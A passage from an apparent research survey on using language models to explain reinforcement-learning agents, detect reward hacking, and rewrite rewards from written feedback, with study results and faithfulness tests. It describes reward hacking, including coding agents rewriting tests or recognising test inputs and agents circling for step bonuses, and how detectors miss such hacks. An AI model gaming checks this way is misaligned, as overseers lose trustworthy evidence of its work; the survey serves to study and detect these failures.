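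The researchers used a short prompt that gave the basic facts and a long one that added the environment's full documentation. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, on six qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness, and it graded correctness against a human-written explanation. One of the researchers then read every graded explanation and found the grades mostly reliable.

Explanations from short prompts scored higher, mainly because the models followed instructions better and wrote more concisely. Correctness changed little overall. GPT-5 scored slightly above DeepSeek-R1 on most qualities, and Llama 3.2 scored well below both. Only Llama's explanations were more correct with the documentation.

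In another test, the researchers disguised the spacecraft task by removing its name and reversing the order of the numbers describing the state. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 then scored the same or higher for helpfulness but lower for correctness, while those from DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure. The differences were modest, and a model might still recognise the game from the numbers. Even so, this test better reflects the situation of a designer with a new environment, which no model can remember from its training. For that designer, how helpful an explanation sounds may be a poor guide to whether it is correct.

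Suntharamoorthy and colleagues are also concerned about actions that look wrong but aren't, such as a hard burst of thrust that keeps the spacecraft steady. Their frozen lake has a simple example. The agent there sometimes slips at right angles to the direction it chose. In a failure printed in the paper, the agent is at the left edge of the map with a hole immediately to its right, chooses right and falls in. The safest choice from that square is left, into the edge, because the agent then stays put or slips up or down, never into the hole. But an agent that kept pushing against the edge would look broken. The short prompt doesn't mention slipping, so a model could only have learned about it in training.

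The study can't show how often models make this mistake, because all 91 episodes ended in failure and the prompts told the models so. The failures were also visible without any explanation. For instance, the total reward in the printed landing episode is about −250.

### Summaries of a whole policy

A policy may fail only occasionally, and reading fifty separate explanations to find the pattern is tedious. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) presents SySLLM, a system that summarises many attempts at once. A hand-written program called a captioner turns each observation and action into a sentence about, for instance, what the agent is facing or which way it turns. The system logs these captions with the reward accumulated so far. For agents in small grid worlds, it gives GPT-4 Turbo the logs from 50 attempts and a description of the environment, and asks it to summarise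 the agent's behaviour.

GPT-4 Turbo writes ten summaries. A second model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system averages the ten embeddings and keeps the summary fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues found that the closest summaries tended to be vague and the furthest ones too specific. This method picks a typical summary, but it doesn't check whether the summary is true. All ten come from the same model and captions, so they could share a mistake or all omit something missing from the captions.

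The summaries identify some patterns of failure. According to one summary, an agent acting at random in a world with a locked door toggles doors repeatedly and picks up and drops keys without using them. That agent's success rate was zero, so a designer would already have known something was wrong. None of the nine agents learned from a deliberately faulty reward. The summariser is given the accumulated reward, so it might well describe a circling boat as highly effective.

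To check SySLLM's summaries, Admoni and colleagues showed about two minutes of video of each agent to experts, who were graduate students who train such agents, and asked them to write their own summaries. SySLLM covered 84.0 percent of the points the experts made, counting partial matches as half, and the experts accepted 83.9 percent of SySLLM's points. The experts agreed with one another about 70 percent of the time, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. These figures measure agreement about the agents' behaviour, not whether a reader could find a fault.

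Every expert rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Neither the captions nor a video could establish this claim about the policy's computation.

The user study had 192 participants after exclusions. Each watched a two-minute video of an agent and then compared SySLLM's text summary of it with a summary made of video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an established method for picking out important moments. Of the participants, 75.5 percent chose the text. In a second task, participants saw either a text or a clip summary and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. They did this for three agents, and accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips for any of them. For one agent, participants who had read the text were significantly more confident.

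Participants preferred the text, but the study found no evidence that it helped them recognise an agent, let alone diagnose its faults. Some comments suggest a reason for the preference. One participant wrote that the summary explained why the agent turned at random corners, and another said that they had identified "strategies and code that the agent is using". SySLLM had no access to the agent's network, so these readers mistook a plausible description of behaviour for a report of the policy's computation.

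### People who diagnose and repair

In *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), participants could question a bot that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* and then correct its answers. The bot answered by filling in a template with two features of the situation, the action it chose, how likely that action was to be safe, and the goal it was pursuing.

A program fills the blanks from the bot's own records. It chooses the features that appear most often in situations the bot values about equally. It names the goal by simulating the next two seconds, adding up each reward term separately, and reporting the one with the largest total. The sentence therefore gives some of the same information as a log of reward terms, but only for a single moment. Users could also ask "Why didn't you jump right?" and get a comparison between the bot's action and the one they suggested.

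To correct the bot, a user changed the features, action or goal in the blanks with drop-down menus. The system then trained the bot for a few seconds in a small environment that matched the description, with the chosen goal as the only reward. It copied what the bot learned into the main policy wherever the same features appeared. Each repair took about 5 to 30 seconds and changed the policy but not the original reward function.

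The researchers designed a level that exposed three bugs. The bot ran into enemies when coins were overhead, died when a platform cut short its jump, and jumped in circles forever when an enemy was trapped between a pipe and a platform. The explanation for the endless jumping was that the bot was running left "to achieve goal Kill an enemy". This is useful because it identifies the part of the reward the bot was pursuing while it made no progress. In the paper's example repair, the user changed the action to a fast jump to the right and the goal to making progress.

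None of the thirteen participants was an expert in reinforcement learning, though eight had a computer science background and all had played the original game. Twelve got the bot through the level, and eight made every change they wanted. Fixing the three bugs took about 25 minutes on average. Nine preferred to ask only "Why didn't?" questions, so people seem to find contrast useful too.

Twelve successes out of thirteen are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 64 percent to nearly 100 percent. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Nobody used the same menus without the explanations, and the participants could see where the bot got stuck just by watching. The study therefore shows that non-experts can repair a bot with this system, but not how much the explanations contributed.

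Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to find the causes of the bugs by training eight new bots with conventional reward shaping. Two of these bots still had all the bugs, and the other six had only one, running into enemies. The researchers tentatively concluded that a misspecified reward caused two of the bugs and that the bot's inaccurate model of the game caused the third. The participants had repaired bugs of both kinds without being told which was which, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the person who made it understood the cause.

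### Faults found, faults missed and false alarms

Critics are best at finding faults that are visible in one place. In the coding benchmark, Deshpande and colleagues compared each detector's description of a hack with the correct category. The models scored between 0.6 and 0.95, out of 1, for mechanical hacks such as rewriting a test or recognising its inputs. They scored between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that can be recognised only by considering what the work was for, such as padding code to look well documented or taking the answer from information the agent wasn't meant to use. The human reviewers handled both kinds well. The boat circling in the lagoon is an example of the harder kind, because hitting targets is part of the game and circling is a fault only given the purpose of a race.

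Deshpande and colleagues read 34 runs per model to see why detectors missed hacks. Detectors often cleared a run because the user in the log had accepted the work, even when the user had plainly not noticed the hack. They also tended to clear agents that were open about their shortcuts, and they attributed some hacks to poor engineering. When detectors were right, they usually quoted the offending code and worked out its consequences, for example that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values.

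Critiques of robot behaviour sometimes identified a fault without giving a designer anything to act on. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, the critique was that the robot lifted a bag "without securing the contents" and carrots fell out. This was true, but the robot's mistake was failing to hold the bag's opening shut. Other critiques attributed the fault to an unrelated event or one that never happened. GPT-4V rarely criticised behaviour that was fine in context, although it once criticised a robot for letting go of scissors that a person already held firmly.

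Measuring false alarms requires runs with nothing wrong in them, and some of these studies had none.

| Study | Faulty runs | Sound runs | What the text was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Two videos per case | One video per case | Human lists of faults |
| Memmel and colleagues, own benchmark | 27 | 27 | Other scoring methods; in a separate test, a success signal |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 268 | 249 | Human labels |
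| Suntharamoorthy and colleagues | 91 | None | Human explanations, other prompts and other models |
| Admoni and colleagues | Not labelled | Not labelled | Expert summaries and video clips |
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | Three bugs | None | Nothing |

None of these studies compares critiques with the simple statistics that a designer could log anyway, such as success rates, repeated states or the total for each reward term. The studies can therefore show that a text was accurate, popular or useful, but not that anyone needed it to find the agent's faults.

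The clearest false-alarm figure comes from the coding benchmark, where models unanimously flagged 3.5 percent of the benign runs as hacks, so each model must have flagged at least that many. In practice, most runs may be benign, and then even this rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a hack, a detector with this rate would wrongly flag about 350 benign runs and correctly flag at most 100, and someone would still have to read all the flagged runs to tell them apart.

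## Trials in which written feedback is used to rewrite the reward

A correct critique of a reward can still lead to a bad change. Several research groups have therefore tested the whole sequence, in which an agent trains, a person or a program comments on the result, the reward is revised in response, and an agent trains on the new version. Most of these trials measure how often the agent then completes the task. An improvement doesn't prove that the comment identified the fault correctly, because a language model may write a better reward on a second attempt whatever the comment said.

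### Comments from people

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method for people who can recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can write a good reward. The agent trains for a while on the original reward. The user then looks at its ten best attempts, as ranked by the current reward, and marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour. Reviewing the best attempts makes sense because reward hacking scores well by definition.

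The user also explains each mark in one of three restricted forms. They can point to a feature of the situation, such as a car's position across the road, point to the actions, or write a short rule, such as "more than five orders in a week". ITERS keeps whatever the explanation mentions and randomises the rest, which turns one marked stretch into 10,000 similar ones. A neural network learns from these to predict how many times the user has marked a given kind of behaviour. In the next round of training, the agent gets its original reward plus a penalty that grows with the network's prediction for its last few steps. A weight, λ, scales the penalty.

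One of the three test agents moves around a 5×5 grid. It loses 1 point for each step forward and gains 1 for reaching the goal, while turning doesn't change its score. Walking several steps to the goal would lose more points than the goal gives, so the agent turns on the spot. More training would not fix this, because turning on the spot is the best policy under that reward. After the user marked sequences of four turns and pointed to the turns as the reason, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the correct reward. This took an average of three marks over 50 rounds.

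An agent that ordered stock too often needed between four and five marks, while a car that changed lanes too often needed about 123, because there are many ways to weave through traffic. The weight λ also had to be tuned by hand. On the grid, 0.1 worked best, and 0.05 was too weak to correct the agent's behaviour within 50 rounds. A λ of 0.2 was slower than 0.1, and Gajcin and colleagues suspect that it penalised almost everything the agent did.

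A program simulated the user who gave this feedback. It marked stretches that met a fixed condition, such as more than two lane changes in five steps, and supplied the matching explanation, always without error. No run used marks without explanations, so the trial can't show what the explanations added. Anyone able to write the rule about five orders a week could have put a penalty for it straight into the reward. ITERS would be most useful for behaviour that people can spot but can't define, but the trial tested only behaviour that had already been defined in the program.

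Once language models could write reward code, users could comment in ordinary sentences. In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task in plain English and a description of the simulator written as Python classes. GPT-4 wrote a reward function, and an agent trained on it. A user then watched a video of the agent, looked at its learning curve and typed a comment, without seeing the code. GPT-4 used the comment to write a new reward function, and a new agent trained on that.

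In one trial, a simulated four-legged robot was supposed to lie down, but it lay the wrong way up. The user commented that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and under the next policy the robot lay down as the user wanted. The comment described the behaviour and the intended objective but didn't mention the reward, so GPT-4 had to work out what to change in the code. The original instruction partly caused the error because it didn't specify which way up the robot should be.

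In another trial, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another. GPT-4 wrote some first drafts of the reward after seeing an expert's reward for a similar task. Two rounds of comments on those drafts raised the success rate from zero to almost 100 percent. Drafts written without an example improved much less. Comments may therefore work best when the reward is already close to right and the user can see the one thing that is missing.

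Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, and they knew how the system worked. They also did not test how well GPT-4 revised its code without a comment, so some of the gain may come from having second and third attempts.

### Training statistics put into words

Text2Reward requires a person to watch a video after every round. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the language model statistics from training instead. The model writes 16 reward functions at a time, and an agent trains on each. Eureka keeps the function that did best on the task's own measure of performance for the model to improve in the next round. The first batch and five further rounds take 96 requests to the language model.

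Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, wanted something cheaper. Their system, CARD, makes one request per round and usually runs for two rounds. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

A program, not a language model, writes CARD's feedback. At regular intervals during training, it records the average return, the length of the attempts, the success rate and the total for each term of the reward. It puts these figures into a text template and adds step-by-step readings from the attempts with the highest and lowest returns. Much the same figures exposed the corridor loop. When this feedback helps, that is evidence that the figures are useful to a language model, but it is little evidence about critiques.

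CARD also checks a revised reward before training an agent on it. It takes attempts by earlier agents, some successful and some not, and recalculates the return each would have received under the new reward. If too few of the successes outscore the failures, CARD skips the training and the reward is revised again. Failed attempts often last longer and so can collect more reward, which could make a sound reward fail the check. Sun and colleagues therefore divide each return by the number of steps.

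Dividing by the number of moves also hides loops. Under the corridor's original bonus, the straight walk earned 1.87 in 10 moves, or 0.187 per move. The 23 forward-and-back pairs earned 1.86 in 46 moves, or 0.040 per move. The faulty reward therefore passes the check easily, even though an agent trained on it would pace forever, because training maximises the total reward and a loop adds to that total for as long as it continues. The check also covers only attempts by earlier agents, so it misses any loop that none of them found.

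CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks. Sun and colleagues print the revisions for one of these, unlocking a door. The first revision added a reward for rotation and changed some weights, but did not affect the success rate. CARD then reported that successful attempts should earn more than failed ones. In the second revision, the model added a large reward for completing the task and dropped the rotation term, and the success rate rose substantially. On two of nine tasks, however, a third round made performance considerably worse. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model had made unwanted changes to a reward that was already good.

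Eureka builds each round on the single best function so far, which discards most of the information from earlier rounds. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function in a tree, with the reasoning behind it, its score and its training statistics. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search method, chooses which function to develop next, balancing those that have scored well against those rarely tried. The language model may then change the function's structure or weights, borrow terms from the best functions elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of revisions so far, or try something completely different.

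Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent and Eureka on seven simulated robot tasks, allowing each method 80 reward functions per task. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the performance of an agent trained directly on the task's own measure and 1 is that of an agent trained on an expert's reward. With GPT-4o-mini writing the rewards, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. A cabinet-opening task exaggerates the gap, because the expert's reward barely beats the task's own measure there, so small differences become large scores. Without that task, the averages are about 1.25 and 0.83, and with the stronger GPT-4o they are about 1.34 and 1.19. The feedback still consists of scores and curves for each reward term, so the gain comes from making better use of old feedback.

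Numbers help little when nobody has a formula for the desired behavior. For example, a robot dog meant to trot may earn a high reward for moving forward while pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) has a video-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watch each trained agent and describe how its movement differs from the request. ROOT stores these critiques in a tree along with the reward code and the statistics.

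Before each revision, one language model proposes a change and another looks for objections, such as an earlier attempt that failed. A third decides which old reward to start from and what to alter. It also writes down the expected effect on behaviour, which ROOT later compares with what the new agent does. This comparison is unusual among these systems and gives some indication of whether the diagnosis was right.

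ROOT's advantage over other methods depends on the measure used. When a video-language model rated how well the behaviour matched the request, ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the next-best method. People preferred ROOT's agents in 51 to 63 percent of pairwise comparisons, a smaller advantage. Sadikoglu and colleagues also calculated performance from the simulator's records, and ROOT came first on three of seven tasks by this measure.

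For a sideways "crab-crawl", the video model rated ROOT's agent clearly the best, at 4.44. But on the simulator's measure of the gait, ROOT's agent scored 48 percent, compared with 65 percent for Text2Reward, whose score varied a lot between runs. Either measure could be missing something, but a video model's rating probably favours ROOT more than the simulator's measure does, because ROOT uses a video model to guide its search.

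### A reward treated as code to debug

Wang and colleagues ran the most informative controls. They treated a bad reward as a program with a bug and tested which parts of the feedback help a language model fix it.

The main tasks are small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor also has three stages and is set along a corridor. The environment gives no reward until the agent has finished the task, so learning is slow. After 3,000 episodes without reward shaping, agents succeeded 2.3 percent of the time on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.7 percent on KeyCorridor.

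The loop begins when a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes a reward function in Python from a description of the task. The function can use the agent's position, what the agent is carrying and a short text about each event, such as picking up the key. It can also keep a record of which events it has already rewarded, which allows one-time bonuses. An agent then trains on this reward for 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, the reward needs no revision.

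Otherwise, a program applies threshold rules to the results. As in the corridor example, it warns of reward hacking if the mean reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 percent. If both values are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak to guide the agent. Another rule checks for stalled learning. The language model receives any warnings, along with its previous code, the success rate, the mean reward and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, an agent trains from scratch on the latest version for 3,000 episodes.

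The circling agent comes from DoorKey-8×8. The model had written a reward that gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to collect it by walking in circles. Its reward was high, but its success rate was about 5 percent. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, stepping forward forever would yield 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal in these grid worlds gives at most 1. Turning gives no reward, so walking in circles yields less than 2, but this can still match or exceed the reward for reaching the goal. The rule for reward hacking detects this case.

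Wang and colleagues also print every revision from a different DoorKey-8×8 run. The first version gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The agent succeeded 29 percent of the time. The model removed the repeated bonus and added one for getting further across the grid than before, which raised success to 67 percent. Larger bonuses and more reward for exploring raised it to 78 percent. The last revision removed the repeated exploration bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long, and the fully trained agent succeeded 99 percent of the time.

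Under the published thresholds, none of the rules could have fired during these revisions. Even the lowest success rate, 29 percent, is too high to trigger the warnings about hacking or weak bonuses. The rule for stalled learning requires more than 1,000 episodes, but the test runs lasted only 500. The model still removed the bonus for holding the key. A likely reason is that the fixed list in its prompt included advice not to add per-step bonuses.

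### Which part of the feedback helped

Wang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the feedback. In one control, they gave the language model its code, the success rate and the mean reward, and told it only that the results were suboptimal. In another, they added the fixed list of common mistakes but gave no warnings about the particular agent. They repeated each condition with about ten random seeds, so that both the reward functions and the training varied.

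| What happened before full training | DoorKey-8×8 success | KeyCorridor success |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with metrics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with metrics and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with metrics, the list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three functions, no revision | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Full feedback did significantly better than metrics alone on both tasks, so the written content helped. On KeyCorridor, a model told only that its results were poor did worse on average than one that never revised the reward. The fixed list accounted for most of the improvement on that task, raising success from 11.5 to 70.7 percent.

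Only the warnings in the text diagnose the particular agent, and their contribution is uncertain. Results with full feedback did not differ significantly from those with the fixed list on either task. On DoorKey-8×8, the ten-point gap comes almost entirely from one seed, where the agent succeeded 1 percent of the time with the list and 100 percent with full feedback. Wang and colleagues see this as a hint that warnings might help an agent succeed in a difficult case, but it might also be luck.

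The list reflects mistakes that people found by reading the model's earlier reward functions. Human diagnosis was therefore useful, but it happened beforehand and was given as general advice. That advice alone may have been enough, and the model could have received it before writing its first version.

To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the model a complete description of the programming interface and the same advice from the start. They compared agents trained on its first reward function with agents trained on the revised one. Each pair shared a first function and a random seed. They ran the comparison with Haiku 4.5 and two stronger models, ten times for each task.

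| Model | Task | First function | After revision | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

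Five of the six differences were positive, but none was statistically significant after correction for running six tests. The tests were too weak to rule out a benefit from revision. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four of the ten runs and left six unchanged. The test flips the signs of the differences in every possible way and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. Four non-zero differences allow only 16 combinations, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125, however large the improvements are. A few dozen runs might be enough to show whether revision helps.

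Starting with good advice helped more clearly on DoorKey-8×8, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this comparison directly. Haiku's first reward function led to 58.3 percent success with the basic prompt and 79.2 percent with the better one. Feedback has less to fix when a strong model starts with a full description of the interface, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost no room to improve on that task.

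Another way to improve on a poor first reward function is to write several and keep the best, which requires a success rate but no written feedback. Wang and colleagues had the language model write three reward functions independently and kept the one that did best in a short test run. Agents then succeeded 92.3 percent of the time on DoorKey-8×8. Revision with full feedback scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference was significant.

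In another comparison, Haiku wrote two reward functions, then revised the better-scoring one twice using only metrics. This method and revision with warnings both used the better prompt, up to four model requests and up to 4,500 training episodes. Without warnings, the average was 98.4 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7 percent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 percent with warnings. Again, neither difference was significant.

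Selecting among first drafts of the reward function works well on DoorKey-8×8 because the drafts vary widely in quality. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. They estimate that the choice of function accounted for 96 percent of the variation in success (confidence interval 66 to 100 percent). An extra draft therefore helps a lot, regardless of what prompts the model to write it.

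Extra training explains much less of the improvement. Agents trained without shaping, for the same total number of episodes as the revision loop, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9 percent on KeyCorridor. The loop did repair rewards, but the controls don't show how much of the repair depended on a correct diagnosis. Wang and colleagues measured success after each change but did not score the accuracy of the warnings.

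### The effect of a false alarm

A false warning can do damage because the language model will try to fix a fault that isn't there. Wang and colleagues saw this when they first applied the loop, with that check still on, to HalfCheetah and Hopper, simulated running and hopping tasks. These tasks had no success event to record, so the success rate was always zero, while the mean reward on HalfCheetah was around 2,000. The rule for reward hacking therefore fired in every round, and the model repeatedly removed reward terms that had been helping.

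They then replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stopped rising. This ended the false alarms but did not clearly improve the scores.

| Condition | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function, no revision | 2,190 | 485 |
| Revision with false alarms | 2,040 | 525 |
| Revision with the replacement rule | 2,215 | 472 |

Returns varied by hundreds of points between runs on HalfCheetah and by more than a hundred on Hopper, so none of these gaps is strong evidence of an effect. The Hopper agent even scored slightly higher with the false alarms. Its main problem was too little training. It reached 882 when trained on the default reward for 1,600 episodes, the loop's total budget. The false alarms clearly led to worse editing decisions, but the scores don't show how much those decisions hurt performance.

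False alarms may also occur in tasks that do have a success signal. An agent that has learned to pick up the key, but not yet to open the door, can collect bonuses without succeeding. Its reward may be good, and the agent may only need more practice. In a test with three seeds, removing the rule for reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule had been triggering unnecessary revisions.

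The same test gives good reason to doubt this result. Removing the rule for stalled learning lowered success from 71 to 18 percent, even though the rule could never fire in runs of 500 episodes. The 53-point drop must therefore have come from variation between runs, which could easily explain the 29-point rise too.

Another experiment also fails to support the false-alarm explanation. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward threshold for the hacking rule from 0.5 to 1.0, which should make false alarms less common, success on KeyCorridor fell from 53 to 48 percent. When they lowered the threshold to 0.3, which should make false alarms more common, success was 74 percent. Each setting had at most five seeds and the results varied greatly, so these figures don't show that false alarms help, either.

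KeyCorridor results vary so much that even the main figure is uncertain. The full system reached 86.7 percent in the ten-seed trial, but 71, 55, 53 and 40 percent when rerun with the default settings and three to five seeds. The fixed list's 70.7 percent falls within this range. The full system's advantage over metrics alone, which reached 11.5 percent, is more reliable.

One of those reruns was part of a test of the short event descriptions available to the reward function. Removing the descriptions raised success on KeyCorridor from 55 to 87 percent over five seeds. Wang and colleagues looked at the code and think the descriptions may have led the model to write overly specific rules. The variation makes this result uncertain too, but there's no sign that more text about events improved the rewards.

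### Feedback that leaves the reward unchanged

Written feedback can also help an agent without changing its reward. GOLF uses it to help the policy learn, and SEAL uses it to change what the agent observes in training. The interactive explanations for the *Super Mario* bot led people to repair the policy without changing the original reward function.

These methods suit an agent whose reward is sound but whose training has failed, such as the gridworld agents that walked into the water. Advice about where to go, or an observation that made the water easier to recognise, could plausibly have helped them.

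The same help may make matters worse if the agent's reward is wrong. In the corridor with the original step bonus, an agent that learns more efficiently will discover sooner that pacing earns the most reward, and one that sees the corridor more clearly will pace more reliably. Feedback may steer the agent into the goal for a while, but further training on the same reward would favour pacing again.

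A designer can tell which kind of help is needed by guiding the agent through the task once and comparing that return with what the agent earns on its own. If the guided attempt earns less, as in the corridor, the reward has to change. If it earns more, as on the island, the designer should keep the reward and work on the training.

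## Tests of whether an explanation reflects how the policy decides

A designer may know what an agent does, and even which part of the reward is at fault, without knowing what the policy responds to. For example, they may not know whether the CoastRunners boat turns because it detects that a target has reappeared.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately represent a model's reasoning, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. "The boat turns because a target is about to reappear" would be plausible even if it were false. Researchers rarely know the correct explanation, so most tests of faithfulness are indirect.

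### Ways to test an explanation

One test is to change something the explanation cites, for example by delaying the boat's targets. If the boat still turns at the usual moment, the explanation is probably wrong. It could still be partly right if either of two cues, such as the target and the boat's position, is enough to make the policy turn. If the boat turns later, the target matters, but other things the explanation leaves out might matter too.

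Language models make this test noisier. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input. A changed answer in a single run is therefore weak evidence, and experimenters need to compare many runs with and without the change. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse.

Another approach is to ask whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show an observer a model's answer to one question and ask for a prediction of its answer to a similar question. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. If the observer's accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the score is:

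(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent removes a third of the errors, so it scores 0.33. A perfect explanation scores 1, a useless one 0, and a misleading one less than 0.

The test's result depends on which similar questions the experimenters choose. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. This doesn't help an observer predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the observer doesn't know what weight the model would give the bill. An explanation can also give good predictions but be wrong about the mechanism. "The boat turns every few seconds" would predict the boat's movements in the lagoon even if the policy was tracking the targets.

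If an agent writes out its reasoning before acting, experimenters can edit the text and see whether the action changes to match. If the action stays the same, the edited part probably had little influence. A matching change shows that the text affects the action, but the original text may still have omitted something that mattered just as much.

Finally, experimenters can compare the features that drive a decision with those that the explanation emphasises. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes making this comparison with feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced an output. The method scores the features once for the decision and once for the explanation, and the explanation counts as faithful if the two sets of scores agree. However, the scores are only estimates, and they don't show how the model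 used a feature. An explanation could correctly mention the boat's distance from a target but get its effect backwards.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

### Explaining a policy that has no words

When a policy produces only movements, a separate model has to write the explanation. That model's information about the policy limits how faithful the explanation can be.

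In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain a policy's behavior using only its actions in different states. They train a decision tree to imitate the policy. For any state, the path through the tree to an action is a short list of rules, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble. A program puts these rules into words, and a language model uses them to explain the action. A stored log isn't enough for this method, because training also requires finding out what the policy would do in states that the imitating tree reaches.

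The researchers tested the method on a simulated rescue team, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They had written the agents' rules by hand, so they knew each agent's true strategy and could check the explanations against it. The most revealing cases were moves that fit either of two strategies. For example, an engineer walking east might be exploring every room before clearing any rubble, or it might be on its way to clear some.

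Some agents explored first. GPT-4 identified this strategy in 18 of 20 cases when it was given the rules from the tree, but in none when it was given either a sample of the agent's states and actions or no information about the agent's behaviour. Without the rules, it described the agents as trying to clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as possible. Other agents followed a fixed route and ignored victims and rubble. GPT-4 identified this behaviour 80 percent of the time with the rules and almost never without them.

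An explainer that fills in missing information from the task description is a serious problem for anyone diagnosing a reward. A reward-hacking agent doesn't do what the description would lead a reader to expect, so the explainer will tend to describe hacking as a genuine attempt at the task.

The rules also reduced invented claims. GPT-4 sometimes invented more when given sampled states and actions than when given no information, apparently because its answers were more cautious without any. Even with the rules, it often got details wrong. When exploring agents were heading somewhere several steps away, it named the right strategy 90 percent of the time but the right destination or target only 25 percent.

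In a user study by Zhang and colleagues, 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with a tree-based explanation as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with an explanation based on sampled states and actions. The explanation based on sampled states and actions therefore appears to have been worse than none, though the paper doesn't report a test of that comparison.

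The participants nevertheless showed no significant preference between the two kinds. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented claims. Asking users which explainer they prefer is therefore a poor way for a designer to choose one.

The tree copies the policy's actions but may select them by different rules. In recordings of the lagoon, the boat always reaches the same spot just as a target returns, so a tree could fit the recordings equally well with a rule about position or a rule about targets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no explanation written after the fact is guaranteed to represent the actual decision process, but argue that a rough account can still be useful.

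#### Giving the explainer information from inside the policy

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, used information from the network itself to explain the decisions of agents they had trained to balance a pole on a cart and to land a spacecraft. For each decision, they applied Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. They gave the language model these attributions with the state, the action and a description of the task.

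The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on soundness and on fidelity. Soundness measures whether the explanation is correct about the physics and connects the action to the agent's objective. Fidelity measures whether the explanation includes the features with the largest attributions. The scores on the spacecraft task with an ordinary prompt varied widely between models.

| Model and method | Soundness | Fidelity |
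|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, ordinary prompt | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, repeated critique and revision | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary prompt | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on example explanations | 1.90 | 1.81 |

With the ordinary prompt, between 27 and 42 percent of explanations from the large general-purpose models contained factual or logical errors. A typical error would be to say that the spacecraft fired its left engine to correct a tilt to the right, when that engine corrects a tilt to the left. The test covered only 15 states per task, so small differences between models mean little.

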